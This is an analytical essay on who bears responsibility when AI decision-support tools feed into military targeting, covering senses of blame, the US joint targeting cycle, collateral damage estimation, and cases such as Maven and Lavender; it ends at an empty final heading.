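# Who is responsible when an AI output is one input among many in a decision

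## What it means to be responsible for a decision with many inputs

Responsibility for AI-assisted decisions is a subject on the border of ethics, law and public administration. It concerns who should take the blame, give an explanation or pay when such a decision harms people. The hard cases come from organisations, such as hospitals, banks, welfare offices and armed forces, where many people contribute to a decision and software supplies one input. Military targeting (choosing targets, approving attacks on them and carrying the attacks out) is a good main example because its steps, posts and approval thresholds are written down.

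A decision pipeline is a sequence of steps in which different people and systems supply, check or approve parts of one decision. In an invented example, an intelligence officer correctly records a building in a database as a militia's weapons store. Two years later, the militia has left and a charity has opened a clinic there. The clerk who maintains the database skips the yearly review, so the building is still listed as a weapons store. An AI system combines the database with phone records and drone video and puts the building on a list of suggested targets. An analyst spends four minutes on the suggestion and confirms it. She doesn't open a folder, available to her, that contains a newer photograph with a red crescent visible on the roof. A lawyer reads a file that describes the building as a weapons store and clears the strike. A commander approves it. An aircrew fires, and nineteen people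 in the clinic die.

American military targeting is a real example of a decision with many inputs, and Defense One (2026) lists the steps. A commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander the consequences of various strikes. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for the units that carry it out.

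A reporter, a widow's lawyer and a general could each ask who is responsible for the nineteen deaths and mean something different by it.

### Five senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because it was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it, though he always held the winter storms responsible. Courts also found him responsible in a legal sense, criminally for negligence and civilly for the loss of life and property. Hart identified a capacity sense too, roughly the mental competence to understand reasons and act on them. This sense helps little in the clinic case, where every human participant is a competent adult. *Responsibility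 beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) draws two further distinctions that do matter there, separating blameworthiness from accountability and both from liability.

*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault, so even storms and software can have it. In the clinic case, nearly everyone and everything involved has it: the officer who wrote an accurate label, the clerk, the AI system, the analyst, the lawyer, the commander, the crew, and even the charity that chose the building. It is therefore a poor guide to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. The person clearly caused the explosion, but whether they deserve blame for it is a separate question.

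*Role responsibility* covers the duties of a post. The clerk has to keep the entries current, the analyst to check what the software suggests, the lawyer to advise, the commander to decide, and the crew to hit the right building and break off if something looks wrong. Each person is responsible for something different. These duties exist before anything goes wrong, and a disaster can still happen when a person has fulfilled theirs. Van de Poel and Sand borrow the political theorist Robert Goodin's account, in which being responsible for a result means seeing to it. The responsible person satisfies themselves that some process will produce the result, checks now and then that the process still works, and steps in when it does not. By that measure, the lawyer may have done his whole job. It is less clear that the commander did, since his duty extends to the process that delivers files to his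 desk, and the yearly reviews had lapsed.

*Blameworthiness* means deserving blame. On the facts given, the clerk and the analyst are the most likely to deserve it, for reasons explained below.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as a ruined career. Publishing information does not meet the definition, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it. A two-page summary of the clinic strike issued by the air force would therefore provide transparency but not accountability. The commander is accountable if a board of inquiry summons him, questions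 him and can end his career. The clerk may belong to a different agency and the software's maker to none, in which case perhaps no forum can summon either of them.

Accountability also has a lower threshold than blame. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of a person who slaps someone in mid-conversation. The victim may fairly demand an explanation because it is reasonable to suspect that the person was in control, even if the cause turns out to be a seizure. The board can therefore be right to summon the commander and then to clear him, while the clerk, who did something wrong, is never questioned.

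*Liability* means legal exposure to punishment or to paying compensation. Its moral counterpart is the obligation to put a harm right, and philosophers disagree over how closely that obligation depends on blame. Van de Poel and Sand cite Hart for the view that only the blameworthy have this obligation and Tony Honoré for the view that causing the harm can sometimes be enough. Negligence is one common ground of legal liability. Greenberg, in *What Does It Say About Me?*, explains it as causing harm by taking less care than one should have. A doctor who prescribes a drug without asking about allergies is negligent. Ordinary negligence can lead to civil liability, but criminal liability often requires gross negligence. The analyst's failure to open the folder might therefore justify a claim for money without being a crime. That claim might be against the state that employed her rather than against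 her personally.

### The conditions of blame

People are usually to blame for an outcome only if they did something wrong and met three other conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists these three, which most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act without outside compulsion.

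Much killing in war is lawful, so wrongdoing there has to be judged by a special standard. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, name three principles that govern attacks, whether or not they involve AI. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage he anticipates. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm. In the clinic case, everyone believed the target was a weapons store, and the main failure was in verifying it. The clerk and the analyst may therefore be responsible, but not the officer who wrote the label, because it was true when he wrote it.

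The causal condition excludes people whose failings did not contribute to the outcome. A second clerk who skipped the review of a different building acted just as badly but played no part in these deaths. The condition is harder to apply when dozens of people each contributed a little. This is one source of what scholars call the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many contributed.

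Van de Poel and Sand borrow a distinction between two kinds of control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. *Regulative control* is the power to act otherwise or bring about a different result. *Guidance control* requires only that the action come from the agent's own decision process, that this process respond to reasons, and that the outcome depend in the right way on the action. Fischer and Ravizza hold that guidance control is enough for blame, which matters in a hierarchy. Suppose the analyst's superior would have overruled any objection she raised. She then had no power to save the clinic. But she did confirm the target on her own judgement, and guidance control does not depend on interventions that never took place, so she is not excused just because her superior would have overruled her. Haste is a better excuse, because an analyst with a hundred suggestions to clear in a shift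 may be confirming by reflex, with hardly any response to reasons.

The remaining condition is knowledge, and most of the argument about the clinic would be about it, since nobody from the analyst to the crew knew what the building was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example. John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. To deserve blame, it seems John must have been aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow and, some philosophers add, some alternative. If he thought the button was a light switch, he was aware of none of this and seems to have an excuse.

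But he may lose the excuse if the ignorance is his own fault, perhaps because he threw away the instruction booklet or walked past a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill". The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term *benighting act* for an earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later. *Culpable ignorance* results from a blameworthy benighting act, and most philosophers think it is at most a partial excuse. *Innocent ignorance* is the kind that a person could not reasonably have avoided. In the clinic case, the crew's ignorance is innocent, assuming nothing visible from the aircraft showed what the building was. The analyst's looks culpable because of the folder. The commander's could be either. He has an excuse if he had good grounds to think the reviews were up to date, but not if he knew they had lapsed and approved strikes anyway.

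Philosophers dispute how far back this goes. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy argue that a benighting act is itself blameworthy only if the person knew at the time that it was wrong. In an office where everybody takes four minutes and nobody opens the folder, the analyst thinks she is doing her job properly, so on this view she is blameless, and quite possibly so is everyone else. Opponents reply that it is enough if she could reasonably have been expected to know better, or was able to. They also object to Zimmerman and Rosen's requirement that the wrongdoer be consciously aware of the wrongness, because people could then escape blame by taking care not to think. Negligence law is closer to the opponents' view, since liability depends on the care a person should have taken. The dispute matters in practice for organisations because, under the strict view, the more ordinary careless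 checking becomes, the fewer people deserve blame for its results, which seems backwards.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

The AI system in the clinic case is a *decision-support system*, which is software that proposes, ranks, describes or checks options for a human who formally decides. Blanchard and Bruun divide the work of such systems into describing a situation, predicting what will happen and recommending what to do. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapon systems.

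An autonomous weapon that mistakes a clinic for a weapons store attacks the clinic unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. People who use an autonomous weapon have to weigh distinction and proportionality before they switch it on, and the worry is that circumstances change afterwards. With decision support, a person weighs them for each attack, and the worry is how much that person relies on the machine. Decision support is also used much earlier, in choosing targets and planning attacks, so an early error passes through many more people before it does harm and has more chances to be accepted as fact without being rechecked.

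The line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can blur in use. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which detects and selects targets. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target, and in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages it on its own. The hardware is the same in both modes. Blanchard and Bruun add that an operator who passively approves whatever a decision-support system recommends has in effect turned it into an autonomous weapon.

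*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) sets out the usual terms for people's roles, which are similar. A *human in the loop* has to authorise the use of force. A *human on the loop* supervises a system that can detect and fire by itself, and may have only a time-limited veto. With a *human off the loop*, the whole process runs without human involvement or oversight. Approving and monitoring differ in what happens when the person is inattentive. If the commander in the clinic case had fallen asleep at his desk, the building would have survived. If he had fallen asleep while monitoring a system that fires unless someone objects within thirty seconds, nineteen people would have died, and the inquiry would be examining his failure to object instead of his decision to approve the strike.

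### The claim that a human approval secures accountability

Armed forces that use AI commonly stress that a person decides. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that "Humans are always in the loop in this process", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

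Cooper was talking about who decides. One could easily infer that whoever decides also answers for the decision, and there is some support for that inference. Blanchard and Bruun report that states have agreed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, so some human has to carry it. An approval records who gave it and when, which gives an inquiry someone to summon. A person who expects to be summoned has a motive to read the file carefully.

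Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, rejects the idea that a human in the loop assures accountability, mainly because errors can carry over from one step to the next. A faulty detection can lead to a faulty judgement of a target's value and then to a faulty attack. If the people at the earlier steps could not have spotted the machine's mistake, neither could the person at the end, so it would be unreasonable to hold that person responsible. He also denies that accountability is simply present or absent, since a military can hold the wrong person to account or give a soldier only a verbal reprimand over the deaths of several civilians. Bode worries that the human in the loop may be a reassuring presence with no real effect on what happens.

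Rules for automated decisions, in and beyond the military, nonetheless commonly require a human in the loop. For this to secure accountability in Bovens's sense, the person who approves the decision must owe an explanation to a body that can question and judge it, and must face a real prospect of consequences. If those consequences include blame, they are fair only if the person also had enough control over the decision and knew enough about what went into it. The claim is that human approval meets all these conditions.

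## How a military strike is decided, and where AI enters

How much the commander in the clinic case could have known depends on what information he received and who had checked it. US forces choose, approve, attack and assess targets through a public six-phase procedure called the joint targeting cycle. Its manual is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Staff may run several phases at once or go back a step. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) has the same six phases, so at least the outline is current.

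### The six phases

*Phase 1* produces the commander's guidance. The joint force commander, who leads all the services' forces in an operation, turns instructions from the President and the Secretary of Defense into objectives and priorities. He also sets the criteria for identifying targets and decides who else may validate or approve them. Everyone after him takes this guidance as given. In the clinic case, someone above the analyst probably decided, perhaps months earlier, how sure she had to be before confirming a weapons store. That decision also affected every other building she looked at.

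In *Phase 2*, target development, analysts start from an enemy system, such as the fuel supply, and break it down into components, individual targets and the critical parts of each target. For each candidate target, they open an electronic folder that holds the intelligence, planning and legal information. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, the folder serves as the evidence that a building is, for example, an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store, and analysts must follow rules for citing their sources in it. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes a bold-type warning in a Pentagon manual that careless target development can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions".

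Two checks, vetting and validation, can follow. In *vetting*, intelligence agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency check whether the folder describes the target correctly, including its location and function. In *validation*, a board or similar body checks whether the target, as described, fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the directives on when forces may fire). A validation board could approve the clinic as a target without making any mistake of its own, because the folder describes it as a militia's weapons store, which is a lawful target.

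Vetting might have caught the error. In 2009, the intelligence agencies voted on each target, according to the Joint Staff's briefing slides, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), but the 2018 manual makes vetting optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reason that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take attention away from the riskiest ones, so they reserve it for targets that the commander considers likely to be mischaracterized or to have both civilian and military uses. This is sensible, but it depends on someone recognising which targets are risky, and the clinic looked like a routine weapons store.

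An agency's doubts do not bind the commander either. According to the manual, vetting is meant to clarify risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". The agency gives an opinion, and the commander remains fully responsible for acting on it.

Validated targets go onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if there are conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions. The air, land and sea commanders nominate targets from these lists, and staff merge the nominations into one ranked list for the joint force commander to approve.

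A separate no-strike list covers places that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect, including hospitals. In the Joint Staff slides, no-strike objects also include facilities whose function is unknown. So giving a building the wrong label may remove the protection it would have had with no label. Checking the list would have saved the clinic only if someone had told the people who maintain the list that a clinic had opened.

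*Phase 3*, capabilities analysis, matches targets with weapons. Weaponeers enter the target's size, shape and hardness into a model, along with details such as the weapon's angle of fall, and the model calculates a probability of damage. Trained specialists then estimate collateral damage, the harm to civilians and civilian property, using a step-by-step method with its own rules. All of them take the target's identity as given. A wrong identification hardly affects the weaponeers' result, which depends on the physical properties of the building and the weapon, but it can greatly distort the estimate of civilian harm. For example, specialists who think a hospital is a weapons store have no reason to count patients.

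*Phase 4* is the commander's decision. Staff condense each folder into a brief and add the weapon options, the collateral damage estimate and the odds that the weapon will get through. They present a recommended plan to the component commander (the head of the air forces, for example), and the joint force commander normally hears a summary of the result. He can approve, reject or change the draft list, or delegate the approval. If he approves a list of eighty targets from a summary, he has authorised eighty strikes but probably hasn't considered each one separately.

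The *target engagement authority* is the commander with the power to approve a given strike. The rules of engagement assign this authority based on the type of target and the predicted civilian harm, and the most sensitive cases go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews the choice of targets and the assignment of forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want one available at every level of command. But the lawyer only advises, usually from the same file as everyone else, and can ask how old a photograph is but can't personally review the drone video for every target on the list.

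In *phase 5*, units receive their orders, plan the mission and carry it out. They can see the reasoning behind the nomination as well as the coordinates, so a careful planner has a chance to notice if that reasoning is poorly supported. The forces involved must also have positive identification, which the Joint Staff define as "reasonable certainty" that the object is a legitimate military target. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Unlike anyone earlier in the chain, the crew can see the building on the day. They can spot a queue of people at the door, but they are less able to tell what is stored in the basement, so they rely on the folder for that.

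*Phase 6* is combat assessment. An initial damage report, due an hour or two after information comes in, usually relies on a single source and records little more than whether the strike hit. A second report some hours later draws on more sources and covers how well the target can still function. Analysts also assess collateral damage at this stage, but they judge the strike against the function the target was thought to have. An analyst who compares aerial pictures of the ruined clinic with a folder about a weapons store may well report that a weapons store was destroyed, and that report becomes part of the record any inquiry starts from.

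### Targets that appear at short notice

The clinic strike was an example of *deliberate* targeting, in which staff plan attacks on targets they already know about. *Dynamic* targeting deals with opportunities that come up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. Some of these are known targets that were not due for attack that day. Others, such as a vehicle that turns up near a raid, are not on any list.

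Dynamic targeting has six steps of its own: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Someone detects a possible target, and sensors then confirm its identity and exact position and follow it if it moves. In the "target" step, operations staff do most of the work of phases 2 to 4 of a planned strike: they validate the target, check the legal and other restrictions, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage and get a decision on whether to strike. The attack and a first assessment follow.

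The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standard of diligence as in a planned strike but accept less detail. A target is ready for attack once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. A single aircraft with both cameras and weapons may complete the first five steps, with a much shorter approval process. For time-sensitive targets, such as an enemy leader who has just been located, the joint force commander accepts a higher risk in advance, and the Joint Chiefs favour giving the decision to whichever command post has the best information.

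Planned strikes are therefore more vulnerable to old information, and short-notice strikes to hasty judgements about new information. In a short-notice strike, the person who gives the final approval has fewer colleagues to rely on and less time to question them, so the decision depends more on the commander's guidance from phase 1. An officer who fires within that guidance can fairly assign some of the responsibility to whoever wrote it.

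### Where software supplies an input

Computers were part of this process well before the current wave of AI. The 2018 manual has an appendix on "targeting automation", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff classify as decision-support technology. A web service assembles target folders on request from several databases. Other programs recommend pairings of weapon and target. The central intelligence database copies itself continuously between hundreds of nodes around the world, so an out-of-date label on a building quickly spreads to other nodes. Two officers who look up the building in different countries and get the same answer may think they have two sources, when both are reading copies of the same record.

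The Joint Chiefs were already worried about people relying on automation for expertise they should have themselves. Their example is weather data. If one machine passes it directly to another, the person who uses it may not know its weaknesses or whether a forecaster has looked at it, and may make a risky decision based on expired information. The same could happen with other kinds of data.

AI systems now supply inputs at several points in the cycle. Computer vision marks vehicles, people and buildings in drone video, which helps with target development and with the "find" step of dynamic targeting. Data fusion combines feeds such as a radar track, an intercepted message and a shape on video into a single object on one screen. The officer sees the combined object and may not see that the link between the message and the shape was a guess. Other software nominates and ranks targets, which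 determines what analysts look at first and, if time is short, which targets they don't look at. Software can also draft the target package, the folder and brief that go up to the commander. In the clinic case, a tidy draft that left out the newer photograph would have made the analyst more likely to make her mistake and anyone above her less likely to notice it.

### Maven and its early record

Project Maven is the Pentagon's main programme of this kind. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) describes its two main elements. The first is a set of computer vision algorithms, which contractors and the Pentagon trained on huge amounts of drone video and other imagery. The second is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which combines feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text in a single display and helps staff detect threats, study people's routines and track targets. Google was the first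 technology partner, but it withdrew in 2018 after protests and Palantir replaced it. In 2026 the deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders that the system would become a program of record, which secures its use across the military, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

One early use of Maven became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi recounts that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, which led the commander on the ground to call for a strike on it. According to Barakat, a survivor who later spoke to NPR, he and two friends were on their way home from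 work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat is telling the truth, the mistake was a human's judgement that the people inside were a threat. Yet without the detection there might have been no attack. The software therefore plausibly has causal responsibility for the deaths even though it made no error, and checking its output for accuracy would not have prevented them. The ground commander was a human in the loop, but he had minutes at most to decide, with a raid in progress 300 metres away.

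Somalia offers more cases, although it is hard to tell how many of them involved AI. Maven arrived at an airbase there in December 2017, according to Manson. In November 2026, Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, and The Intercept published a comparison of the two years before that date with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny gives the figures:

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
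|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher toll per strike accounts for roughly 19 of the 54 additional deaths. Software built to find more targets faster could explain the increase in strikes, but so could a government's decision to strike more often.

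The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This removed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. These changes could produce the whole pattern without Maven. However, about nine months of the "before" period fell after the new designation, so the timing of these changes does not match the comparison exactly either. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot tell which ones involved Maven.

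The death counts are uncertain. The counts for the two periods add up to at least 104 civilian deaths, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the entire campaign, presumably because that page leaves out the less well-supported reports. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths.

According to Manson's book, the first Maven models correctly detected objects less than 30 percent of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers first trained the models on Somali footage. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali data does not support that claim, but it is too muddled to refute it. It does show that the US military used an immature tool in a place where, as Manson put it, "the operational risks of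 messing up weren't as high", though the risks to Somalis were presumably no lower.

### Gospel and Lavender

Maven's early models mostly detected objects. Two Israeli systems reportedly went further and nominated targets. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, and Lavender marks people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had then produced 100 in a day.

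Most public information about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. According to them, the system gave residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people. That number depended on the cutoff officers set. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system about 90 percent accurate and received approval to use its lists widely. After that, officers said, they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

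At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Abraham's sources said the system sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Nearly all of these people could be men, so checking that a target was male would not catch the errors. The officers formally approved each target, but their check could not detect most of the errors they knew the system made.

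The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the military was describing what its rules require and the officers what people did on a busy shift. The officers were anonymous, and only records of individual reviews could settle who is right. But a rule requiring independent examination is weak evidence that analysts carried it out, particularly if they had a long list of targets and were under wartime pressure.

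### What each contributor can check

Few people in the American cycle can check the most important fact, which is who or what the target really is. The analyst who develops the target is usually best placed to check it, and AI is speeding up that analyst's work more than anyone else's.

| Contributor | Contribution | What they can realistically check |
|---|---|---|
| Joint force commander | Objectives, priorities and the standard for identifying targets | Whether staff follow the guidance and carry out reviews; only a few individual targets |
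| Software developers | Tools that detect, fuse, rank or draft | How often the tool errs on test data; nothing about a particular building on the day |
| Keepers of the database and the no-strike list | Labels and locations | The age and source of an entry; a change of use only if someone reports it |
| Target analyst | The target folder, and confirmation of the software's suggestions | The original images and reports, given enough time |
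| Vetting agencies | An outside opinion on what the target is | The folder against their own intelligence, but only for targets the commander sends them |
| Validation board | A finding that the target fits the guidance and the law | Whether the target as described qualifies; seldom whether the description is true |
| Weaponeers and collateral damage specialists | The choice of weapon and a forecast of civilian harm | Their own calculations and the surrounding buildings; seldom who is inside the target |
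| Military lawyer | Legal advice | Whether the stated facts justify the strike, and how old they are |
| Target engagement authority | Approval | The brief, the staff's answers to questions, and whether the earlier checks took place |
| Aircrew | The attack | What is visible at the time; not why the target was on the list |
| Assessment analysts | Damage reports | Whether the weapon hit; deaths under rubble only with information from the ground |

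## How expected civilian deaths are estimated and who may accept them

A commander deciding on a strike usually receives a short rating of the danger to civilians, such as "low", and sometimes a number of expected casualties. Analysts produce both through *collateral damage estimation*, a step-by-step method that every US command must apply in the same way. The result affects which weapon the crew may use, what time of day they may attack, and how senior the person approving the strike must be.

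Two editions of the rules, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009, 2015), are public. A training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021) cites an April 2018 edition, which the trade publication Defense Daily describes as classified, so parts of the 2015 procedure may have changed. The public editions also lack the most important figures. The tables of weapon effects are on a restricted network, the population table is a blank form, and the limits on casualties are in each operation's rules of engagement.

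### Five questions and five levels

Under the 2015 rules, forces have to answer five questions before they attack a target. In plain language:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or serious environmental hazards within reach of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
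4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is the harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and do the rules of engagement require a higher commander to decide?

In both editions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. Even so, they reworded the first question in 2015 to make clear that the analyst who estimates the damage is not mainly responsible for identifying the target. The analyst confirms that someone else has identified it, and stops if nobody has. This division of labour is sensible because other staff know more about the target, but their mistakes can make the forecast wrong.

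The analysis then has up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target, using a radius from the tables, and looks for anything civilian inside it. The radius combines the reach of the weapon's effects with an allowance for inaccuracy. That allowance is the square root of *d*² + *t*², where *d* is how far the weapon may land from the aimpoint and *t* is how far the target's recorded position may be from its true one, each measured as the distance that covers 90 percent of cases. Errors of 6 and 8 metres, for example, give an allowance of 10 metres.

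If the hazard area contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analyst normally stops. Otherwise it is "high", and the analyst goes on to the next level, which has tighter restrictions on the weapon and usually a smaller radius.

| Level | What the analyst assesses | What a "low" estimate permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the target is identified, lawful and purely military, and what is within reach of the most far-reaching conventional weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
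| 2 | The hazard area for precision-guided weapons in general | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | The hazard area for a specific warhead and fuze | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The effect of blast on nearby types of building, usually with the bomb exploding underground or inside the target | That warhead, usually with a delayed fuze |
| 5 | The number of civilian casualties | The planned attack, perhaps only by day or only by night |

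A few kinds of target need a level 5 estimate regardless of the results at the other levels. They include *dual-use* buildings, which have both a military and a civilian function, and places where the enemy is holding civilians as human shields. A target also needs a level 5 estimate if its level 3 hazard area reaches civilians in a known outdoor gathering place, such as a market.

"Low" has a different technical meaning at different levels. At the first three, it means that a person standing in the open in a summer-weight uniform has a less than 10 percent chance of being seriously wounded. At level 4, the limit is on structural damage to buildings, on the assumption that civilians are indoors. At level 5, "low" means only that the expected casualties do not exceed the limit in force. If that limit is ten, a commander who hears "level 5 low" may be approving a strike that analysts expect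 to kill or injure ten civilians.

The restrictions also create military risks. A small bomb that explodes deep underground may fail to destroy the target, and a crew that has to approach from a particular direction may fly over enemy guns. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore present the levels as a way to balance the risk to civilians against the risks to the mission and friendly forces.

When a short-notice strike leaves no time for a formal estimate, a forward observer, an air controller or the aircrew can make a "field" estimate, usually a spoken one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of the method with more room for error. They want a certified analyst in the approval chain and a record for later review.

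### From floor area to casualties

The level 5 estimate uses a short formula for each building or outdoor area that the weapon may affect:

*Casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor*

The analyst multiplies a building's length, width and number of floors to get its area, then counts only the share inside the hazard area, rounded to the nearest 5 percent. Population density comes from a table for the region that lists houses, schools, hospitals, restaurants, warehouses and other civilian uses, with separate columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. If staff have watched a place and know how many people are usually there, they can use that figure instead.

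The casualty factor is the fraction of those people likely to be killed or injured. It is 1 for people outdoors and in dual-use targets. For people inside other buildings, it is 1 if any part of the building is in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building is only in the outer half. The analyst adds up the results, includes any known human shields and rounds up. An estimate of 60 means 60 people killed or injured, although people often discuss these numbers as if they counted only deaths.

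A hypothetical building, with illustrative densities and limits, shows how much depends on its label. It has two floors, each 100 feet by 60 feet, for a total of 12,000 square feet. Suppose a school holds 5 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 0.2 by night, when only a caretaker's family is there, and the limit is ten casualties.

The database first lists the building as a barracks. Its occupants are presumably soldiers, whom the estimate doesn't count, and the density table has no row for barracks. If nothing civilian is nearby, the analyst stops at level 1 with a low estimate, and expected civilian casualties are zero.

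Suppose someone then corrects the entry to "school". Educational sites are normally on the no-strike list, so the analyst stops at level 1 again, this time because there is no lawful target. The estimate of civilian deaths includes the children only if forces still want to attack the building or something close to it.

Suppose a militia has its headquarters in some of the school's classrooms. If the command classes the school as a dual-use target, the analyst counts everyone inside as a civilian unless better intelligence is available. If the whole building is in the hazard area, the estimate is 12 × 5 × 1 = 60 by day and 12 × 0.2 × 1 = 2.4 by night, which rounds up to 3. If the school is instead purely civilian but next door to a target, with half its floor area in the outer part of the radius, the daytime estimate is 6 × 5 × 0.25 = 7.5, which rounds up to 8.

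| Label on the same building | Day estimate | Night estimate | Result with a limit of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracks | 0 | 0 | Low; almost any conventional weapon |
| School | None | None | No lawful target, so no strike |
| School with a militia headquarters inside | 60 | 3 | Low, but "night attack only" |
| School next to the target | 8 | 1 | Low at any hour |

The estimate for a daytime strike is zero in the first row and 60 in the third, although the building may contain the same people in both cases. An analyst who received the "barracks" label could do every calculation correctly and never find out about the children. The formula gives the same result whether a clerk, an intelligence officer or an AI system supplied the label.

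Other choices also affect the estimate. The 2009 rules required counting everyone in a dual-use building, while the 2015 rules require counting only those in the part within the hazard area. If the weapon's radius covered a quarter of the school with the headquarters, the daytime estimate would be 60 under the old rule and 15 under the new one. In the last row, moving the aimpoint slightly closer to the school could put a corner of the building in the inner half of the radius, which would raise the casualty factor from 0.25 to 1 and the estimate from 8 to 30.

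### Who controls the label

The 2009 rules erred on the side of protection by making it harder to remove a building from the no-strike list than to add one. Except in urgent cases, only the combatant commander (who heads a whole region or function) or his representative could change a listed building's status, and the command had to record the date and reason. Commands could add a building before anyone had verified what it was.

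The Joint Chiefs of Staff also encouraged commands to generate the list automatically from the function codes in the intelligence database. An official who approved the codes and the automated process thereby approved every building on the list, including those he had never heard of. This is an early example of a person approving a rule for producing outputs rather than the outputs themselves.

The rules on old imagery provide a separate check on the label. In 2009, analysts could not use pictures more than 90 days old, or more than 180 days old if the area showed no sign of change. The 2015 rules let them use older pictures but require them to tell the commander about the added risk. In the clinic case, such a warning might have led the commander to ask for a newer photograph, which was available in the folder.

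### What the estimate leaves out

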